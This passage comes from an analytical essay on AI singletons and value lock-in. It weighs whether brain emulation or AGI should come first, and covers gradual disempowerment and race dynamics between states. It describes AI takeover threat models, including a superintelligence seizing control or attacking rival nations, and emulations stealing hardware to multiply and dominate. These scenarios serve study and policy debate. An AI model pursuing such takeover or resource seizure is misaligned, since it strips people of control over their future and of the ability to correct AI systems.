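Copying alone therefore helps most with succession and disloyalty. Foreign armies and freer countries stop being threats only if the regime rules the world or every other government is also totalitarian. But a ruler who needs no successor also avoids much of Caplan's dilemma, so a dictatorship of copies might last a long time even among freer rivals.

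It might also govern badly. If officials had saved Stalin's mind in 1950 and kept returning it to that state, he would have had to run the economy of 1985 with the ideas of 1950. If he had kept his memories, he could have learned, but his views might also have changed.

Other technologies could also help a regime stay in power. In a passage quoted by Econlib, Caplan suggests that a regime might use genetic tests to identify likely dissenters. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, mentions longer lives for leaders and better lie detection, which could keep anyone but true believers out of office. It adds that a regime ruling over simulated beings might reset the whole simulation to a point before the regime lost control.

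Caplan also worries about a singleton formed by agreement. He sees fascism and communism as movements that believed the world faced a grave danger and that only great sacrifices could avert it. A similar fear, for example of engineered pandemics, might lead governments to unite and put everyone under surveillance. He therefore opposes merging nations into larger unions. 80,000 Hours is less sure, because greater global unity might also help prevent catastrophes.

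Caplan estimated on Econlib in 2008 that there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. A later version of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Both figures are guesses, since neither outcome has ever occurred.

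### Storing goals and preventing drift

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make much longer rule feasible, because institutions run by AGI could preserve detailed goals and pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim that this would be technically possible, not that it is likely or desirable.

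Their argument starts with storage. People pass on an institution's aims through texts and training, and each generation may understand them a little differently. A computer can copy a file exactly and repair damaged copies by comparing them with the others. Suppose each stored copy of a binary digit has a 1% chance of corruption between repairs, independently of the other copies, and the computer restores the value that most copies show.

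| Copies | Chance that the majority are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 11 | 1 in 2 billion |

A human emulation might fill a petabyte, or eight million billion bits, so even 11 copies would leave millions of errors after each interval. With 25 copies, the chance of even one error anywhere in the file would be about 1 in 2,700. Practical error-correcting codes achieve similar reliability with much less storage.

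Even a perfectly preserved text can be unclear. For example, a rule to protect "humans" leaves open whether an emulation counts as one. The institution could also store minds, such as emulations of its founders or AI systems that understand what the founders meant. When a new question arose, it could run a fresh copy of one of these minds and ask it. It could also compare its current officials' judgements with those of the stored minds and replace any officials whose judgements had diverged.

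Finally, the institution has to survive. It could keep copies in many places so that no natural disaster would destroy them all. If most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to set it up and given it the means to defend itself, nobody on Earth would be strong enough to overthrow it. A singleton by agreement could therefore be as permanent as one created by conquest, and would preserve whatever bargain its founders struck.

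Before this analysis appeared, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest points in his argument that this could be the most important century ever. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on Cold Takes, he described his main discussion of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy", with no in-depth technical report behind it, though he linked to informal notes by Riedel. The later paper is much more thorough, but it isn't an independent check on the idea because Riedel helped write it.

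### What could still go wrong

Error correction preserves mistakes as exactly as everything else. If the founders misunderstood their own values or wrote them down badly, a fresh copy of the founders might repeat the error each time it was consulted. The institution could allow amendments, but its goals could then drift over a series of them. It would have to distinguish learning from drift, which it can't do by comparing files. Lock-in also requires that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend.

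A singleton that several parties create together is especially at risk from factions, because it is divided from the start. As with Bostrom's conspirators, a majority might eventually find a way to exclude the rest. Copies of a single mind would be less likely to split, but they would all share any weakness that an enemy found.

Bostrom lists cryptography among the obstacles to forming a centralised singleton, but it might also help people organise against an existing one. It works best for people who control their own devices. An emulation may run on a computer that somebody else owns, and the owner might be able to read its thoughts before it encrypts anything.

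A singleton might decay even without an enemy. Hanson's suggestion that organisations rot with age applies to laws, contracts and machinery as well as to officials. Resetting an official can return him to his original state, but it leaves in place thousands of rules that earlier officials added and no one fully understands.

All of this is harder to police in space, because Earth would hear of a distant rebellion too late to stop it. A singleton would have to put its inspectors on the first ships and rely on them to stay loyal without further contact.

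Citizens and other countries might also resist a regime before it had secured itself. *Stable totalitarianism* lists such resistance and serious technical challenges among the reasons to think a locked-in regime isn't particularly likely.

### How small the yearly risk would have to be

If a singleton has the same chance r of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving t years is (1 − r)^t. It has an even chance of collapsing within about 0.69/r years.

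| Yearly risk of collapse | Median life in years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 0.004% | practically none |
| 0.1% | 693 | 37% | practically none |
| 0.01% | 6,900 | 90% | practically none |
| 0.001% | 69,000 | 99% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001% | 690,000 | 99.9% | 37% |

The Soviet Union lasted 69 years, from 1922 to 1991. A regime with a thousandth of the annual risk of collapse would have a median life of 69,000 years. That is longer than all of recorded history, but the regime would still almost certainly end within a million years. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, points out that such a regime could do permanent harm without lasting for ever, if humanity was much less able to recover by the time it ended.

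Nobody knows the right value of r, and using an average would be misleading. Suppose there is a 90% chance that lock-in technology fails, leaving a yearly risk of 1%, and a 10% chance that it works and cuts the risk to 0.0001%. The average risk is about 0.9% a year, which would give the singleton roughly a 1 in 8,500 chance of lasting 1,000 years. In this example, the actual chance is about 10%, almost entirely because the technology might work. We can use past regimes to estimate how often governments collapse without such technology, but they are little help in judging whether it would work.

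The risk of collapse might also depend on how much time the rulers experience, since quarrels and changes of mind take thinking time. If an emulated government ran 1,000 times as fast as people do and had a 0.001% risk of collapsing in each year it experienced, its median life would be 69,000 years by its own clock but only 69 by the calendar.

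## Whether emulation or AGI should come first

In the early 2010s, several writers who thought emulation or AGI might lead to a single dominant power asked which should come first. They compared the technologies largely by the kind of ruler each might produce. An AGI that took over would pursue whatever goals its developers had managed to give it, while emulations would start with the motives of the people they copied.

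### The case for emulation first

In her talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, which presents joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon treats emulation as a stage on the way to AGI. She doesn't expect a world of emulations to last, because if human researchers can design an AGI, emulated researchers can design one faster. She judges emulation by whether going through it first makes a good outcome more likely, and she thinks it probably does.

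One reason to prefer that emulation come first is that people are relatively well understood. Governments could prepare laws and tests for emulations before any existed, but they can't prepare in the same way for an AGI whose design nobody has chosen yet. Emulations would also share human values, though Salamon admitted that this has downsides, illustrating them with a picture of marching soldiers.

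Another reason to develop emulation first is that it could give more time to design a safe AGI. If a project had a four-year lead in emulation, as the United States had with the atomic bomb, and could run its emulations at 1,000 times human speed, the emulations would have 4,000 years of working time. But if a rival could build an ordinary AGI within those four calendar years, the emulations would have to finish first or find some way to stop it.

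A singleton would solve this problem. A government staffed by copies of one tested mind, as Shulman describes, could forbid everyone else from building AGI and then take as long as it needed. Salamon mentions a similar system, in which tested copies fill carefully defined roles and behave more predictably than any human institution, though she thinks moral objections might prevent it. She also lists totalitarianism among the stable states the world could end up in. The plan therefore treats a dominant power as an advantage if the right people hold it.

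In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) compares three routes: emulation, AGI that programmers write from scratch, and AGI that borrows some of the brain's principles without copying any particular brain. Eth ranks emulation as the safest and brain-inspired AGI as the most dangerous. A brain-inspired system would be as messy as a brain, so it would be hard to give it chosen values, and it would lack a person's built-in compassion. For AGI written from scratch, someone would have to specify values such as fairness in terms a machine could use, or find a way for it to learn them. Psychologists could use existing methods to check an emulation for antisocial tendencies, and small errors in the emulation might do little harm because brains tolerate small disturbances.

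Eth also doubts that the first emulations would take over, since seven billion minds of human ability already existed and none had done so. But an emulation might have a million loyal copies of itself, which none of those people had.

Finally, Eth argues that emulations would be better than people at making AGI safe. Society could choose intelligent and ethical people to copy, and fast emulations could give far more feedback to an AI learning human values. If such a team failed, ordinary researchers would be even less likely to succeed. In Hanson's competitive economy, however, employers would copy the most profitable workers. Eth thinks that these workers might be unusually careful and law-abiding, but that their employers might skip safety measures to stay ahead.

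### Smarter people before smarter machines

*Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (Wei Dai, 2011) gives another reason for delaying AGI. Dai thought people were at best barely intelligent enough to build a dangerous superintelligence, and he would be surprised if building a safe one took no more intelligence. He therefore preferred to produce more researchers of exceptional intelligence first, through cloning or embryo selection, or by emulating brains and then enhancing the emulations. If that went wrong, he still expected the future to reflect human values at least partly, which he thought less likely after a failed attempt at AGI.

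In the comments, Wei Dai quoted Yudkowsky's case for working on safe AI directly. Yudkowsky argued that if AI is much harder than enhancing people, such work does no harm, because the enhanced people will arrive first anyway. But if AI is easier, as building a 747 is easier than inflating a bird to the same size, waiting for them could be fatal. Wei Dai replied that dangerous AI might instead be about as hard as enhancement, and safe AI much harder. In that case, trying to build safe AI would take resources from enhancement and make dangerous AI more likely to come first. The attempt might also leak useful ideas or produce a dangerous AI by accident.

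One commenter objected that inventions depend on knowledge as well as intelligence, and knowledge accumulates. The same species that built windmills later built space shuttles. Wei Dai answered that his argument assumed limited time, and suggested a century at most. Another commenter pointed out that very intelligent people might decide to speed up AI, so getting them to reduce the danger would itself be an alignment problem. The same is true of emulations, because a company that wanted AGI quickly could use their 1,000-fold speed-up to build it.

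### Brain research that stops halfway

The arguments so far assume that work on emulation would lead to emulation. Bostrom questions this in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, because a push for emulation might produce brain-inspired AI instead. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), he says emulation research would probably lead to brain-inspired AI before researchers could make even a distorted copy of a person. He considers brain-inspired AI undesirable because its builders could succeed without fully understanding what they had built. He compares them to a student who copies a classmate's exam answers.

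*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems of emulation would be quite bad. Researchers would make partial emulations before a full one, such as an accurate long-term model of one neuron or a working method for copying a small piece of cortex, and AI developers could use these without waiting for the rest. The essay accepts that a true human emulation would be very helpful, since it would be an AGI with roughly human values, but argues that a research programme is much more likely to end up in the 5% to 95% range than to solve nearly everything.

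Researchers might use machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge of the brain. The essay argues that this would weaken the main safety argument for emulation, because the trained parts might make the system more capable without making it more human. The emulation might behave like the original person for half a minute, then slowly become something else as its artificial learning rules changed it.

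Others expect less spillover from emulation research to AI. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene discussed the question and concluded that emulation research might not help AI research very much, because copying a brain need not depend on understanding its algorithms. The two sides disagree about how much understanding a copy requires. Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly offers some evidence for each side. Its wiring produced useful behaviour without any training, but some of its failures came from features that a wiring diagram leaves out. Simulating those features requires a model of how they work, which AI developers might also be able to use.

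Some kinds of research may be safer than others. The Forum essay tentatively makes an exception for mapping the brain's wiring, which doesn't reveal how neurons learn. Eth recommends developing nanoscale probes that could record activity inside living neurons. Eth thinks emulation probably needs these probes and brain-inspired AI may not, so they would help emulation catch up with brain-inspired AI. They might also help brain-inspired AI catch up with AGI written from scratch. But Eth expects emulation and brain-inspired AI to arrive close together, so a gain of a few years is more likely to change the order of those two.

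### Two transitions instead of one

Bostrom expects AI to be the more powerful technology in the end, so if emulation came first and went well, the world would still have to survive a second transition when AGI arrived. If AGI came first and went well, it could presumably manage the arrival of emulation safely.

Let p be the chance that AGI leads to disaster if it comes first. Let e be the chance that the transition to emulation leads to disaster, and q the chance that the later transition to AGI does if emulation has gone well. Emulation first is the safer order only if:

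e + (1 − e)q < p

Suppose p is 30%, and emulations would make the later transition somewhat safer, so q is 20%. Then e must be below 12.5%, which is (0.30 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20). These figures are illustrative. The next table shows how the limit on e changes with q when p stays at 30%.

| Later AGI risk (q) | Emulation risk (e) must be below |
|---|---|
| 30% or more | No value is low enough |
| 25% | 6.7% |
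| 20% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 0% | 30% |

Eth accepts that there would be two transitions but thinks the one to emulation would be much less dangerous than the one to AGI, and that emulations would reduce the later risk. Both claims have to be true by a good margin for emulation first to be the safer order. Showing that emulations would be better at AI safety than people are would establish that the transition to AGI is less risky if emulation comes first, but not how much less risky.

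The formula also favours AGI first by leaving out any emulation risk after AGI. This is reasonable if a single well-behaved superintelligence is in charge by then. But if AGI left several competing powers, one of them might later use emulations dangerously, and AGI first would then involve two transitions too.

Spillover counts against emulation, because research meant to produce it could produce brain-inspired AGI first. If the risk from emulation (e) is 5% and the risk from the AGI that follows it (q) is 20%, emulation first has a total risk of 24%, compared with 30% for AGI first. But suppose brain-inspired AGI has a risk of 45%, and a push for emulation always leads to one or the other. The push then raises the total risk if the chance of getting brain-inspired AGI is above about 29%.

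### How dangerous emulation itself would be

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) write in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the value of e probably depends on the order in which researchers solve the problems. They think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also suggest, less confidently, that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. There would then be more emulations at the start, and if these came from many different people, one lineage would presumably find it harder to dominate.

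The risk also depends on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg expect emulation to be comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time from thieves. If owners can't, a group of emulations could steal hardware, run more copies on it and use those copies to steal more. A small lead could then turn into dominance without any economic growth.

Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommend open research and open-source software, provided people can secure the computers that run emulations. Openness would make it harder for one project to monopolize emulation. It would also give AI developers everything emulation researchers learned, so a policy that reduces e may increase the risk of spillover.

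One reason Bostrom gives for not speeding up emulation is that, if it were certain to arrive before AI anyway, doing so would bring superintelligence closer and leave less time to work out how to control it. He also doubts that emulation would necessarily lead to a slower takeoff. The takeoff might be slower because emulations would use computing power less efficiently than AI can, so the initial hardware would support fewer emulations than AIs. An AI might also combine all the available computing power into one very capable mind, whereas emulations would surpass people only in speed and numbers.

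### If the first transition creates a singleton

The formula assumes that the world must still face the later AGI risk, q, whenever emulation goes well. But emulation might produce a singleton that could delay AGI until it was safe. It might also produce a permanent tyranny. Let g be the chance of a good singleton and b the chance of a bad one, and let e now cover only other disasters. If a good singleton removes the later risk completely and a bad one counts as a disaster, the total risk is:

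e + b + (1 − e − g − b)q

In this table e is 5% and q is 20%, and the risk to beat is again 30%.

| Chance of a good singleton | Chance of a bad singleton | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 24% |
| 40% | 5% | 20% |
| 40% | 10% | 24% |
| 25% | 20% | 35% |

A good singleton removes a 20% risk of disaster, but a bad one removes an 80% chance that things would have gone well without it. So the possibility of a singleton reduces the total risk only if a good one is more than four times as likely as a bad one. This threshold falls as the risk without a singleton rises. If that risk were 50%, a good singleton would only have to be more likely than a bad one.

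How bad the bad singleton would be also matters. Wei Dai thinks human rulers would preserve some human values, which suggests that an emulated dictator would be less than a complete disaster. If such a dictator counted as half a disaster, a good singleton would need to be only one and a half times as likely when q is 20%. But a dictator who enjoyed cruelty could be worse than an AI that simply killed everybody, because human motives include malice as well as compassion.

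### What remains of the question in 2026

AI is now so far ahead of emulation that emulation is unlikely to come first without a major change in policy. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a sceptical LessWrong memo written with help from Claude Opus 4.6, predicts AGI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. It expects human emulation to arrive at least about a year after AGI, even with superintelligent help, and calls six months very optimistic. This is because cultured neurons take months to mature, and a careful team would copy a mouse before destroying a human brain to scan it.

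People still discuss emulation as a way to make AI safer. A participant's account in Lifeboat Foundation's *Whole Brain Emulation* says that a workshop near Oxford in 2023, run by the Foresight Institute, considered whether emulation could help to reduce the risks from superintelligence. The 2026 memo describes three proposals and rejects all of them:

- Copy trusted people and run them fast, so that they can do the most important work during the transition to superintelligence.
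- Start with one emulation and gradually enhance it into a superintelligence that keeps its human values.
- Study an emulation as a working example of human values, and use what it reveals to align other AI systems.

Copying trusted people is closest to Salamon's plan, and the memo's figures make it look much weaker. Each emulation would need the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H100s, an AI chip released in 2022, and would cost around $40,000 an hour. In 2026, 1% of the world's AI computing power could run only about 20 emulations. They could think at most about five times as fast as people, because the chips would have to exchange results after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. A four-year lead would give them 20 years of working time instead of 4,000, and a three-month lead would give them 15 months. These are rough estimates, and newer or specialised chips might do much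 better, but those chips would also benefit the AI systems competing with emulations.

A different problem with enhancement is that it could change someone's personality. The memo points out that small chemical changes, such as those from common drugs, already do this, and making somebody far more intelligent would be a much larger change. On studying human values, the memo argues that language models have learned a great deal about them from human writing, and that researchers can interview living people. This answer is incomplete, because a system can describe compassion accurately without being moved by it. An emulation might show how values guide a mind, but probably too late to affect the first superintelligent systems.

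Salamon mentioned another order, which now looks more plausible than emulation first. A limited AGI that people could partly control might help to develop emulation, and the emulations could then help to design a more advanced AGI. Everybody would have to stop improving AI in the meantime, even though better AI would be cheaper and more useful than emulations. The memo likewise concludes that the best case for emulation requires a global moratorium. In the original plan, emulations would create the singleton that held AGI back, but now some authority or treaty would have to do so before any emulations existed.

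If a moratorium had a 5% chance of collapsing each month, it would have a 54% chance of lasting the 12 months that the memo allows for building an emulation, and a 29% chance of lasting 24. Research done now could improve the odds by shortening the wait, but the memo estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would shorten it by only about nine days. However fragile the moratorium was, those nine days would raise the chance of having emulations before it collapsed by less than one percentage point. The memo also estimates that the same spending would speed up AI by only about a day, which implies little harm from spillover at that scale. The Forum essay's warning is about a programme that makes real progress towards emulation, which would probably cost far more.

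The memo gives a 1% chance that both emulations would be useful for safety and the world would agree on a moratorium. This guess affects the result as much as any technical estimate. Someone who thought the chance was 20% would value the same research 20 times as highly, and would also have reason to spend money on making a moratorium more likely.

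## Which research questions the singleton framing promotes and neglects

People who asked whether emulation or AGI should come first mostly wanted to know which would produce the better ruler. They wrote much less about how either technology would change a world still divided among many powers. This emphasis makes sense for anyone who expects a singleton. If one system will soon decide everything, its decisions matter more than any law or institution people set up beforehand, because the system could abolish them.

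### What becomes urgent

If a system could reassign all property and rewrite every law, its goals would determine what wealth and rights people had. The most urgent research is therefore about which goals it should have and how to give it those goals.

Who builds the first system also matters a great deal. A careful team that finishes second can't help if the winner has already shut it down, so even careful teams are drawn into the race and tempted to skimp on safety.

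People may also be unable to correct the first attempt if it produces a singleton. Suppose each attempt at building an aligned system has a 30% chance of success. If the first system takes over the world, the chance of a good result is 30%. If people can detect and replace failed systems, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 83%. Developers made today's language models fairly well behaved by trial and error on earlier ones. Researchers in 2015 had never seen such a model and could hardly have worked out in advance how to do this. So people who expect a singleton want theory that will work the first time, while people who expect many systems can rely more on experiments.

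| Subject | If one system will decide the future | If many powers will share it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | What should the system want? | How can systems with different goals live together? |
| Builders | Who should finish first? | Who will own the copies, and who can hire them? |
| Mistakes | Can anyone correct the first system? | Can the others contain a faulty one? |
| Property | What will the ruler allow? | Which claims will courts enforce? |
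| Digital minds | Will the ruler care about them? | What wages and rights will competition leave them? |

### What recedes

If the transition to superintelligence lasts for years and several systems share the world, they will have to divide scarce energy and materials, and they might well use prices and property to do it. Some people in AI safety think it is a confusion to ask how superintelligence would affect the economy, because an aligned superintelligence would create the best world it could and a misaligned one would take what it wanted without paying. They may be right if a single system takes over quickly.

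Digital minds also raise legal questions that no court has had to answer. If a woman makes 10,000 copies of herself before an election in a town of 8,000 voters, does each copy get a vote? If one copy commits fraud, do the others owe the victim anything? If an emulation can't pay for its hardware, may the hardware's owner switch it off because the person it was copied from agreed to this beforehand? A singleton with many people in it would face these questions too, but anyone who expects a wise superintelligence to be in charge will be tempted to let it answer them.

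Under a singleton, the welfare of digital minds depends on what the ruler wants. In a competitive economy, it depends on factors such as whether miserable workers are less productive and whether an emulation can leave a bad employer. Economists and lawyers could study these questions now.

Hanson complained about this neglect in *Shulman On Superorgs*, after his technical objections to superorganisms. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute had posted Shulman's paper on its website. Hanson described the institute as dedicated to the idea that a single powerful mind would soon rule the world. He feared that its "obsession with making a god to rule us all (well)" had distracted Shulman from thinking about how emulations would actually live.

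The complaint is about Shulman's motives, so it doesn't show that any of his arguments are wrong. It is also a little unfair to a paper that set out to answer one question. It is more convincing as a description of where people's attention went. Hanson wrote a whole book about the wages, teams and retirement of emulations, and few people followed him. At one point *The Age of Em* had 30 reviews on Amazon and *Superintelligence* had 319, though this is only rough evidence because Bostrom's book came out two years earlier and AI is a more popular subject than emulation. But a single all-powerful machine is also easier to imagine and describe to others than an economy of billions of minds.

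### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose control of its future without any system seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without people. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content, but it would have much less reason to if it depended on taxes from AI profits instead.

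Competition could bring this about even if nobody wanted it. Once AI systems make better and faster decisions than managers, a company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to companies that don't. People may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes it easier for AI to take them. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend the money on lobbying and changing public opinion to remove obstacles to replacing more.

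Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder form of disempowerment from a severe one. In the milder form, people get richer but control a shrinking part of the economy. If they start with 90 units out of 100, and the economy grows tenfold while their share falls to 15%, they end up with 150 units but little influence over what the economy is for. In the severe form, people struggle to meet their basic needs. If AI companies' demand for land and energy tripled the price of everything people buy, those 150 units would buy only what 50 bought before.

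In this scenario, every AI system might do exactly what its owner asks, so Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual systems is not enough. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses the term "multipolar failure" for catastrophes that many interacting systems cause together.

One objection is that people would notice and vote for higher taxes on AI companies or for a guaranteed income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such payments could keep people well off in the milder case. However, people who lived on them would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Another weakness is the assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI, which gradual scenarios share according to the critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). If progress stopped while many jobs still needed people, people would keep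 much of their bargaining power.

Gradual disempowerment could happen under a singleton, although it is natural to class it as a danger of a world with many powers because competition drives it. A world government that lived on AI profits would need its citizens no more than a national government that did the same, and its citizens would have nowhere else to go. Knowing how many powers are at the top is therefore little help in working out whether any of them still needs ordinary people.

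### Problems that can't wait for a superintelligence

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse criticise what they call the "all or nothing" view, that people will either fail to align AI and permanently lose power, or succeed and let AI solve all their other problems. They expect AI to do research so quickly that a century of technological progress could take less than ten years. An AI takeover is one of the dangers they list, along with new weapons of mass destruction, a takeover by the people who control AI, a scramble for resources in space, and harsher competition. They also expect disputes about the rights of digital minds.

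To illustrate such a pace, they compress the century after 1925 into a decade. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Because people wouldn't think any faster, it would be like living through a century of change at the normal speed while being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

An aligned superintelligence could help with many of these problems, but some will arrive before it does. Some opportunities will also close early, such as the chance to agree on sharing power before anyone knows who will come out ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend starting work now on laws for digital minds and for property in space. They also recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across several democracies, so that no one party controls them all.

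How much early work on institutions achieves depends partly on whether a singleton forms. If several powers survive, a treaty on space resources could shape their behaviour directly. A singleton would keep the treaty only if its goals or its controllers led it to. The early work would then matter mainly by influencing who builds the system and what they ask it to do.

### How much effort an unlikely singleton deserves

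A singleton may deserve a lot of attention even if it probably won't happen, because its effects would be large and hard to reverse. To compare research programmes, we can multiply the chance of each outcome by how much the research would improve that outcome.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a singleton and an 80% chance of several lasting powers. If a year's work on singleton problems would raise the chance that a singleton turns out well by 10 percentage points, it would raise the overall chance of a good outcome by 2 points (0.2 × 10). If a year's work on the problems of many powers would raise the chance of a good outcome there by 2 points, it would add 1.6 points overall (0.8 × 2). Work on singleton problems would then be more valuable, even though a singleton is less likely. If the work on many powers raised the chance of a good outcome there by 3 points instead, it would add 2.4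 points overall and be the better choice.

At these odds, singleton research has to achieve more than four times as much in its own scenario. It can achieve less if a singleton lasts and other arrangements don't. For example, if later events would undo half of what research achieved in a world of many powers, singleton research would need to achieve only twice as much.

This compares single projects, but a research community has to divide its people between both subjects. The first few researchers on a question usually achieve more than the next few. If each doubling of effort on a subject brings the same further gain, the community does best by giving each subject a share of its people proportional to the chance of that outcome multiplied by the gain per doubling.

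| Gain per doubling if a singleton forms, relative to the gain if several powers remain | Best share of effort for singleton problems |
|---|---|
| The same | 20% |
| 2 times as large | 33% |
| 4 times as large | 50% |
| 8 times as large | 67% |
| 16 times as large | 80% |

If the chance of a singleton is 20%, research on that scenario deserves most of the effort only if it would be more than four times as useful there as research on a world with many powers would be in that world. It might be, since one team with one design may be easier to influence than a hundred governments and companies. But if the singleton comes from a secret project that ignores outside research, the research could have almost no effect.

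What the next researcher should do depends on how researchers are currently divided, as well as on the best division. In the row where singleton problems deserve 67% of the effort, suppose that 90 of 100 researchers already work on them. The next researcher would still do 4.5 times as much good by working on the problems of many powers.

Wei Dai gives a reason to think research could do little good in a world of many powers. In an exchange with Christiano, he predicted that AI would advance in bursts, each based on a new kind of design, so researchers couldn't prepare methods of control very far ahead. After each burst, careful people would wait until they could control the new systems, while people with short planning horizons, or with values that are easy to give to a machine, would deploy theirs at once and take over more of the economy. He thought only a singleton could prevent this.

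Much depends on how much careful people lose by waiting. If they lose 20% of their share of the economy in each of ten bursts, they keep 11% of their original share. If faster safety research reduces the loss to 2% each time, they keep 82%. Christiano accepted that a singleton could help by blocking a dangerous technology, but he pointed out that this is true of any dangerous technology and doesn't show that nothing else would work. He thought Wei Dai was relying on intuition and a few unrepresentative examples. Nobody knows how long the delays would be, so Wei Dai's claim that only a singleton would work seems much too strong.

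Christiano expects a world full of superintelligent systems and thinks a takeover by any one of them is unlikely. He still considers alignment research about as important as people who expect a takeover do, because whoever uses an AI system wants it to do what they intend. In the same arithmetic, with a 20% chance of a singleton, suppose alignment work would improve a singleton by 5 points and a world of many powers by 2. It is then worth 2.6 points in total, 1.6 of them from the world of many powers. A programme that improved only that world, by 3 points, would be worth 2.4. So alignment can rank first even for someone who doesn't expect a singleton.

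Aligned systems have to perform better in a competitive market than under a singleton. A singleton could accept AI that was 30% less productive because of its safety measures, since it would have no competitors. In a market, customers would buy the unsafe product unless the safe one was nearly as good or a law kept the unsafe one out. Christiano thinks this is the main difference between alignment work for the two cases.

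Alignment also has limits when there are many powers. If two hostile governments each had an AI that served them perfectly, the AI systems might fight the war their governments wanted. People with good intentions still get into arms races and overfish the sea. Some of the institutions that could prevent this might also have to work the first time, because a body strong enough to restrain every power would be hard to correct once it existed.

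### How belief in a decisive advantage affects races

Governments may act on the belief that AI will give somebody a decisive advantage long before anyone knows whether it's true. In 2024 a US government commission on relations with China recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had written that year that countries with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it.

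Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman answer this argument in *The Manhattan Trap* by accepting its main assumption. If the first superintelligence will defeat every other military, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres. If the rival can steal the work instead, the leader loses its lead. Losing control of such a system would be catastrophic for the country that built it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in command of it could overthrow their own government.

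Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two sides are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it believes the other will. In their illustration, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing, so it should hold back whenever *p* is above one ninth.

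That low threshold depends on the figure of 2 for racing alone, which reflects all the dangers of winning. A government that thought it could control superintelligence and avoid a war would choose a higher figure. The next table changes only that figure.

| Value of racing while the rival holds back | Trust needed before holding back is better |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9 | 50% |
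| 10 or more | No amount is enough |

In the last row, racing is at least as good as holding back whatever the rival does, so the trust dilemma no longer exists. The belief in a decisive advantage is therefore most dangerous in governments that are also confident they can control what they build. Persuading such a government that a singleton is possible, without persuading it that control is difficult, could make a race more likely.

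Another of the paper's examples shows how a government could race even though it took the danger seriously. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of fatal loss of control, but that holding back carries a 20% risk of China building one, which it considers equally bad. It therefore goes ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would reverse the decision. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could verify such an agreement because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That is doubtful if commercial systems use the same chips and data centres, and much the same methods.

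Two countries may also disagree about what the race is for. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) sorts experts' views into three groups. Believers in dominance expect the first superintelligence to give its owner control of the world. Believers in extinction expect humanity to lose control of the superintelligence. Believers in replacement expect AI to do much of people's work without upsetting the basic economic and political order. A government that believes in dominance might take extreme measures to stop a foreign project, which a government that believes in replacement would see as an unprovoked attack on an ordinary industry.

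Several of this scheme's creators work for ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, but their warning about mismatched beliefs doesn't depend on that. A bigger problem is that the scheme has no clear place for a future in which AI transforms the world, stays under control and leaves several powers standing. Hanson's economy of emulations would not fit either. If officials learn to think in these categories, they may assume that any very powerful AI must lead to one ruler or to extinction, and they will have no reason to prepare for other outcomes.

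Military writers have also taken up the idea of a singleton. In *The Singleton Paradox*, a journal article written while he worked for US Space Command, Zweibelson (2023) argues that an AI singleton could end war or start a terrible one. He predicts a "singleton arms race" that nearly everyone would eventually join. He imagines the United States, Israel and China all approaching superintelligence at the same time. The first system to reach it might persuade the other countries to stop, or might attack them to remove the threat. He thinks nuclear deterrence has worked so far partly because the people on both sides share a human outlook, which a superintelligent system might lack.

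Zweibelson also uses "singleton" loosely. He writes of a singleton that would run one nation's defence, and of a war between those who have a singleton and those still trying to build one. By Bostrom's definition, a system that can still lose a war to its rivals isn't a singleton. Zweibelson uses the word almost as the name of a weapon, and armies generally want a new weapon before their enemies get it.

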